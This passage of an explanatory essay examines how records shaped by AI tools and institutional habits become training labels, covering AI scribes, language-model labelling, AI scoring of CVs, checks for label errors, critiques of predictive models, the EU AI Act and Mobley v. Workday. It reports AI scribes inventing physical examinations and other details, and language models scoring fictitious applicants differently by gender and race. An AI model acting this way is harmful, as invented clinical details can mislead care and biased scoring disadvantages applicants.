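| Drafting notes | A recording of the visit | The signed note, and sometimes the doctor's edits | A later model trains on the note, on codes taken from it, or on the edits |
| Labelling records | A text and an instruction | A label | A later model trains on the label as if an expert had checked it |
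| Judging applicants | A CV and a job description | A score and the decision about an interview | The decision becomes a label, and rejected applicants have no later outcome |

### Notes drafted from recorded visits

An *AI scribe* records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note, which the doctor edits and signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who used a scribe for 7,545 notes in 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. Of the rated drafts, 18% left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained made-up information, and 5.3% contained an error that could have seriously harmed the patient if nobody had corrected it.

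In the 960 notes with editing data, doctors typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes untouched. An untouched note may have been correct, since doctors found nothing wrong with about two-thirds of the drafts they rated. But one doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, which is hard to explain by the quality of the drafts alone. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who use such tools, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, while 16% said they corrected 10% or less.

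The edits often concern facts that a later model might use as features or labels. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 edited notes from another Californian hospital. Tests and procedures came up in 40% of the edited passages, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Because the sample included only edited notes, it can't show how many errors doctors missed.

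Doctors also change how certain an AI-drafted note sounds, for instance by changing "due to" to "likely due to". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that doctors added such hedges more often than they removed them. Unedited drafts may therefore state some diagnoses too firmly, and software that extracts labels from them would record suspected diagnoses as confirmed.

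Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the scribes invented physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the doctor said aloud that an examination was impossible, but the note had an examination section that described the patient's rash. The scribe may have filled in that section because medical notes usually have one. A model trained on the note could not distinguish the invented examination from a real one.

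A scribe's developer can also train it on doctors' edits as corrections, but this can teach it to make up details. Using data from 30,000 visits, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Actionable Feedback* that more than 45% of the edited notes contained an addition that nothing in the scribe's input supported. (Several of the team work for Abridge, a company that makes AI scribes.) The doctor may have been right, perhaps because she had seen a test result that never came up in the conversation. But a model trained to produce her version from the same input learns to add such details without evidence.

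Real edits are confidential, so the team simulated them using records of 5,821 hospital stays. Three small language models drafted summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match summaries that doctors had written. The team then retrained the small models on the edited drafts. Training on all the edits made the summaries cover more of what doctors had included, but nurse practitioners found the original model's summary more faithful to the patient's records in eight of ten cases. When the team removed additions that the records didn't support before retraining, they found the retrained model's summary at least as faithful as the original's in nine of ten. Ten cases is a small sample, but automated scores on larger test sets were generally consistent with these findings.

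### Labels from language models

Fox and colleagues' error rate also depends on language models, which proposed 13,678 possible errors and then reviewed the more important ones. Clinicians checked 33 of the confirmed errors and upheld 32. But when the team repeated part of the review with a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of possible errors that the reviewing model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in this sample had an error. A single instruction can therefore shift thousands of labels in the same direction, as a hospital's coding guideline can.

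Researchers also use language models to label records, for example to find stigmatising notes, as in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*. Suppose a model searches 1,000 notes from each of two hospitals for falls, and 100 at each hospital mention one. The model misses 10 of these at hospital A and 40 at hospital B, where staff use an unusual abbreviation. It labels 97.5% of the notes correctly, but falls appear to be 1.5 times as common at A as at B. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) warn that errors like these can distort a study even when accuracy is above 90%, and that a majority vote among several models doesn't solve the problem.

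The usual remedy is to have experts label a random sample. Egami and Shin's method is for cases where no correct labels exist, and it requires at least three imperfect labels for each text, for example from three language models. Like Dawid and Skene's method for annotators, it infers error rates from the pattern of agreement among the labels. It then uses those rates to correct the study's final result, such as the difference between the two hospitals.

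Dawid and Skene's method fails if some texts are hard for every model. Suppose half of the notes that mention a fall are hard, and each model misses 40% of those and none of the easy ones. Each model then misses 20% overall. If their errors were unrelated, two models would both miss 4% of the notes (0.2 × 0.2), but they both miss 8% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4). Egami and Shin's method accounts for this by using each text's features, such as its difficulty or its *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content. Difficulty is enough in this example because the models' errors are unrelated among the hard notes alone.

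The method can still fail if the models share mistakes that these features don't capture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that on one set of test questions, two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so choosing the three best models as labellers could make the problem worse.

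Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families and varying the instructions. With four or more labels, an analyst can also check whether the results are consistent with each other. But if every model misinterprets hospital B's abbreviation in the same way, the check may miss the error, and the method will estimate how often the models label a note as mentioning a fall. Somebody who knows the abbreviation would have to read some of the notes to find the mistake.

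### Scoring job applicants

An employer can ask a general-purpose language model to score CVs without training it on the firm's past decisions. An and colleagues (2025) tested five such models on about 361,000 fictitious CVs (VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, 2025). The CVs had randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and names that suggested a gender and race. The models scored each CV from 0 to 100. The table shows how GPT-3.5 Turbo treated three groups compared with equally qualified white men. The last column assumes a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of applicants would pass.

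| | Difference in score | Difference in chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

All five models favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so an employer would need to test a current model separately.

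Because the names were randomly assigned, we know they caused the differences in score, but not which training data made the models respond to them this way. An and colleagues suggest two possible causes: the internet text the models trained on, and later training with human feedback, in which attempts to remove bias may have overcompensated. Copying past employers seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the models favoured women even for jobs that mostly men do. To identify the cause, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the suspect data.

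Many employers leave the final choice to a person, who may follow the model as closely as the participants in *No Thoughts Just AI* did. In that experiment, 528 people recruited online had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two white and two non-white men had equally good CVs, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. Participants who avoided the fifth had to choose two men from one group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how biased they were.

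For well-paid jobs, participants favoured the white candidates about 49% of the time without an AI. The figure was 75% when the AI favoured white candidates 74% of the time, and 90% when it recommended only white candidates. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious bias first seemed to reduce stereotyped choices, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

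These were not real hiring decisions, and professional recruiters might be more independent. If they behave similarly, their choices could introduce the AI's bias into later training labels, as Glickman and Sharot's experiment also suggested.

### Where nobody has followed the error

Nobody appears to have traced an error from a language model's output through an organisation's records and into a later model. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) call for studies of the first part of this path, from the patient's visit to the signed note and then to later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries. They point out that omissions are especially hard for a reviewer to catch, because nothing in the note shows that something is missing.

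The Penn Medicine data end in 2020, before AI scribes were common, so they can't show whether doctors copy a scribe's mistakes as readily as their own. Jeong and colleagues retrained models on edited drafts, but the edits were simulated. The job applicants in An and colleagues' study were fictitious, so no employer could interview them and train a later model on the results.

A hospital could enable such a study by storing each AI draft beside the signed note and marking any passage copied into later notes. If a new model repeated a false diagnosis, the hospital could check whether the diagnosis had come from a scribe, a doctor or a billing clerk.

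## Telling an institution's habits from the facts

Suppose a hospital's records cover two groups of 1,000 people and show an illness in 100 people in group A (10%) and 50 in group B (5%). Group B may be healthier, or both groups may have a true rate of 10% and the hospital missed half of the cases in group B. The database would look the same either way, so no model trained on it can be used to determine which explanation is right. A column showing who was tested wouldn't settle the question, because if group B had half as many tests, doctors may have neglected its members or seen fewer symptoms in them.

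The hospital can find out by retesting some of the 950 people in Group B it recorded as healthy. If the records are right, none of them is ill. If the hospital missed half the cases, 50 of the 950 are ill, and a random sample of 200 should include 10 or 11 of them (200 × 50/950 = 10.5). The chance of finding no ill people in the sample would then be less than 1 in 100,000. With a sample of only 50, it would be about 6%.

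If the sample of 200 contains four ill people, the best estimate is that the hospital missed 19 cases (4/200 × 950) and that the true rate is 6.9%, but anything from about 5 to 48 missed cases would be plausible. Finding no ill people in the sample wouldn't prove that the records are complete, since the hospital could still have missed about 14 cases.

The retest also has to be independent of whatever caused the original misses. A clerk who rereads the same files will probably find nothing under either explanation. A new test that fails on 40% of the missed patients would find about six of them instead of 10 or 11. The retest also needs a sample from group A, because if the hospital missed half of group A's cases as well, the true rates would be 20% and 10%, and group B really would be healthier.

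### A procedure for finding the cause

Rechecking labels would not have exposed the fault in the health-spending algorithm, because the bills used as labels were accurate. Different faults need different checks, and the easiest checks can show where the harder ones are worth doing.

| Step | What it can detect | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map who created each field, and why | Workflow traces, coding rules, blanks that became zeros | Staff time | Staff may describe the official routine instead of the real one |
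| Name the target | Proxies | Agreement among people with different aims | A clear target may still be impossible to measure |
| Compare independent measurements | Proxies and label errors that differ between groups | Collecting or linking other data | Measurements with the same fault will agree |
| Recheck a random sample | Missed cases and false positives | Tests or expert time | It can't supply an outcome that never happened, such as repayment of a refused loan |
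| Vary some decisions at random | Selective labels and the effects of treatment | Losses or harm from worse decisions | It reveals little about people whom the lottery leaves out |
| Log the model's influence | Feedback loops | Software and staff time | It can't show what staff would have done without the model |

The map should show who enters each value, what they use it for, and what the database stores if they enter nothing. In the example, it might show that most of group B goes to a clinic without a scanner, where the label is nearly always 0. That is a good reason to begin the retests there, though it doesn't prove that the clinic misses cases.

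Naming the target means writing down what a perfect label would record before looking at the available columns. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of how a hiring model might measure job performance: sales for a sales representative, one-year retention for a flight attendant, client ratings for a tutor. If a tutoring company writes "students learn more" as its target, it can see that client ratings measure something else and look for test results to compare them with.

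When labels are people's judgements, repeated labelling can show why the labellers disagree. Suppose several doctors read the same scans twice, some weeks apart. A doctor who changes her answer is inconsistent, and one who differs from her colleagues both times has a habit of her own. Chew and colleagues' framework separates these sources of error, and it also allows for tasks with no single true answer, so disagreement is not always error. Two managers who rate the same employee differently may value different things, and averaging their ratings would hide a disagreement the employer needs to settle.

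Making some decisions at random is the most intrusive step. Lenders have approved some loans this way. Hospitals could also withhold some alerts at random, and employers could interview some randomly chosen candidates to learn about them. Where random decisions would be unacceptable, an organisation can sometimes compare lenient and strict decision-makers instead. Keeping a log is much easier, but the organisation has to start it before the model goes into use.

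Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, likewise treat bias as a symptom that can help developers find weaknesses in a system. They catalogue 30 types of bias and 16 methods of verification, and argue that a result is biased only relative to some goal or reference. The gap between 10% and 5% is such a symptom. It justifies an investigation but doesn't prove bias. If group B really is healthier, forcing the model to give both groups equal scores will introduce an error.

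### Repair the data, change the decision or stop predicting

If the retest confirms that the hospital missed half of group B's cases, the hospital can use the sample of 200 to correct the group's rate. To find the missed patients among the other 750, it would have to retest them too. Next year's records will have the same gap unless the hospital also gives the clinic access to a scanner.

Repair is not enough if the model predicts the wrong thing, or if acting on its predictions doesn't help. Liu and colleagues argue for judging a model by its effect on decisions and outcomes, compared with what the organisation would do without it. They describe mixed results from systems in use. At Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. An observational study suggested that Wisconsin's dropout warning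 system had little or no effect. In a large trial of a tool for employment services, caseworkers mostly ignored its suggestions about which programme would help a jobseeker most.

This approach may lead an organisation to change the decision as well as the target. A court that can only jail or release people needs to predict who would miss a hearing. If it can also help people get there, it needs to predict who would benefit from that help. Helping everyone might even be cheaper than predicting.

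Wang and colleagues go further. They use the term *predictive optimization* for machine learning that predicts an individual's future and serves as the basis for a decision about that person. They consider it illegitimate unless its developers can show otherwise, and make seven objections:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The measured outcome differs from the one that matters.
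- The training data rarely match the people about whom the model makes decisions.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- When groups have different underlying rates, a model whose scores mean the same thing for each can't also give them equal false-positive rates.
- A proper appeals process uses up the time that automation was supposed to save.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

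To find examples, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, then chose eight consequential systems. These included COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, and Optum's Impact Pro, the product examined in the health-spending study. They report evidence for all seven objections against each system, 56 combinations in all. In 34 of these, including all seven for a life insurance tool, the evidence is partial or circumstantial. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to companies' secrecy and say that it doesn't make the evidence weak. Secrecy is a good reason to demand more information, but it doesn't show that a particular tool has a particular fault. The objections also grew out of past controversies, so systems that caused no controversy were less likely to influence the list.

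The argument leaves out models trained to copy past human decisions, such as a hiring model whose label is "interviewed". These models can overcome some human bias. In Cowgill's model of hiring, the algorithm copied the bias of a consistent recruiter but overcame that of an erratic one. Wang and colleagues, who treat such models separately, say the models inherit every limitation of human judgement except inconsistency, which is too strong as a general rule.

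People have many of the same faults as models. A loan officer never sees how refused applicants would have repaid, and a recruiter who hires for confidence is using a proxy. Wang and colleagues themselves list noise, cost and bias among the drawbacks of human judgement. If a hospital or court abandons a model, the decisions usually go back to the kind of people whose habits shaped the training data. In the New York bail study, stricter judges would have prevented more missed court dates by following the model's ranking than they did by making their own choices.

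Wang and colleagues answer that human decision-making is messy but lets people keep arguing about values, whereas a model applies one fixed idea of fairness to everyone. A shared model can also repeat one mistake across many employers. They concede that formal models can make discrimination easier to see. An investigator can run the same application through a model twice with one detail changed, which is hard to do with a judge.

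Some economists argue that certain decisions require only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues say they found no real decision of this kind, because in every case the best choice also depended on the action's effects. Bail comes fairly close, since jail prevents a defendant from missing court. But the comparison with the umbrella works only if jail and release are the only options, and it ignores how jail affects the defendant.

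The alternatives to prediction have weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues suggest fixed rules, such as eligibility by category, and *partial lotteries*, which choose at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard. A lottery would let an employer see how people it would otherwise have rejected perform. But the minimum standard can preserve an old habit, for example if it requires a degree that the job doesn't need. Wang and colleagues also doubt that lotteries suit decisions such as bail. Simple formulas may work better there. In one study they cite, a model with two features predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.

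The faults of human judgement are a good reason not to reject every predictive model, but they don't show that a given model is an improvement. Wang and colleagues reasonably demand that developers supply the evidence, because a rejected applicant can't retest 200 people or inspect a training set. That evidence should include a comparison with the existing process, which may be worse. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, since they allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause serious harm. They would keep the model out of use until someone has made the comparison, but a defender could point out that delay also harms people if the current decisions are bad.

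### What the law requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act directly regulates the data-generating process for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, score creditworthiness and sort emergency patients. Developers must manage how they collect, label and clean data, and consider where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were first collected. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, which is close to naming the target. They must look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs.

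Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into the system. Neither article specifically requires a retest of people recorded as healthy, so a developer might examine the records carefully and still miss the fault in the example.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

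In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be the factors that the lender actually used, and saying that the score was too low isn't enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counts against the applicant. In the earlier example of reject inference, the bank could truthfully give self-employment as its reason, and the applicant would not learn that it had labelled 360 self-employed people as defaulters without lending to them.

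Regulation B covers training data in one respect. A lender that wants to use an applicant's age in a scoring system must base the system on data about creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period, and must revalidate it. The regulation doesn't specify how to determine whether refused applicants were creditworthy.

US employment law can hold an organisation responsible for *disparate impact*, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. The plaintiff has to show that there is a significant disparity and that a specific practice caused it. Faulty training data can help explain a disparity, but without a disparity in outcomes they are not enough to win a case.

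### Allegations and findings in Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* tests how disparate-impact law applies to a company that supplies hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. The complaint alleges that the algorithms train only on an employer's current staff, and that one tool learns which protected groups an employer disfavours and recommends their members less often. If the allegations are true, this would be a clear case of a model copying institutional habits.

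Workday disputes the claim about training, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The company told HR Dive that its technology considers only job qualifications and that customers control their own hiring. It also told the court that the tool in question only connects employers to other companies' AI, though it offered no evidence for this at the time.

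A long run of rejections can't settle the matter. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. At that average rate, 100 rejections in a row would happen by chance to about one person in 2,700. But at the company studied in *Hiring as Exploration*, only about one application in 200 led to a job. At that rate, 61% of people who made 100 applications would be rejected every time.

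No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact to proceed. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim. At that stage, she assessed roughly whether the allegations were plausible and did not decide whether they were true.

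The order doesn't settle how much of any disparity comes from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's own algorithms, though the answer could decide who is liable. The judge reasoned that if the software only applied criteria an employer had chosen, it would be no different from a spreadsheet, and Workday would not be liable as the employer's agent. The order also leaves open how to treat software that learned an employer's preferences from its staff.

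In 2026, Lin held that federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In July she refused Workday permission for an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had let claims under California law and a disability claim proceed but dismissed one race-based disparate-impact claim. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

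Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's reply of 10 November. The company opposes the classes and wants to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, which was missing from the data, or give an opinion on causation. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

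Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence in either direction. Most applications fail at any employer, so individual accounts would sound alike even if the software lowered older applicants' chances from 8% to 4%. A more informative test would compare the share of older applicants who got interviews at the same employers before and after those employers switched a feature on. Graduation year could stand in for age, as the court has suggested, although some applicants leave it out.

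Even a clear drop after employers switched the feature on would not show that the algorithms had learned it from existing staff. The court ordered Workday to hand over demographic reports on its own employees, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. But to test the allegation about training, the plaintiffs would need to know whose records the algorithms learned from and what label each record had.
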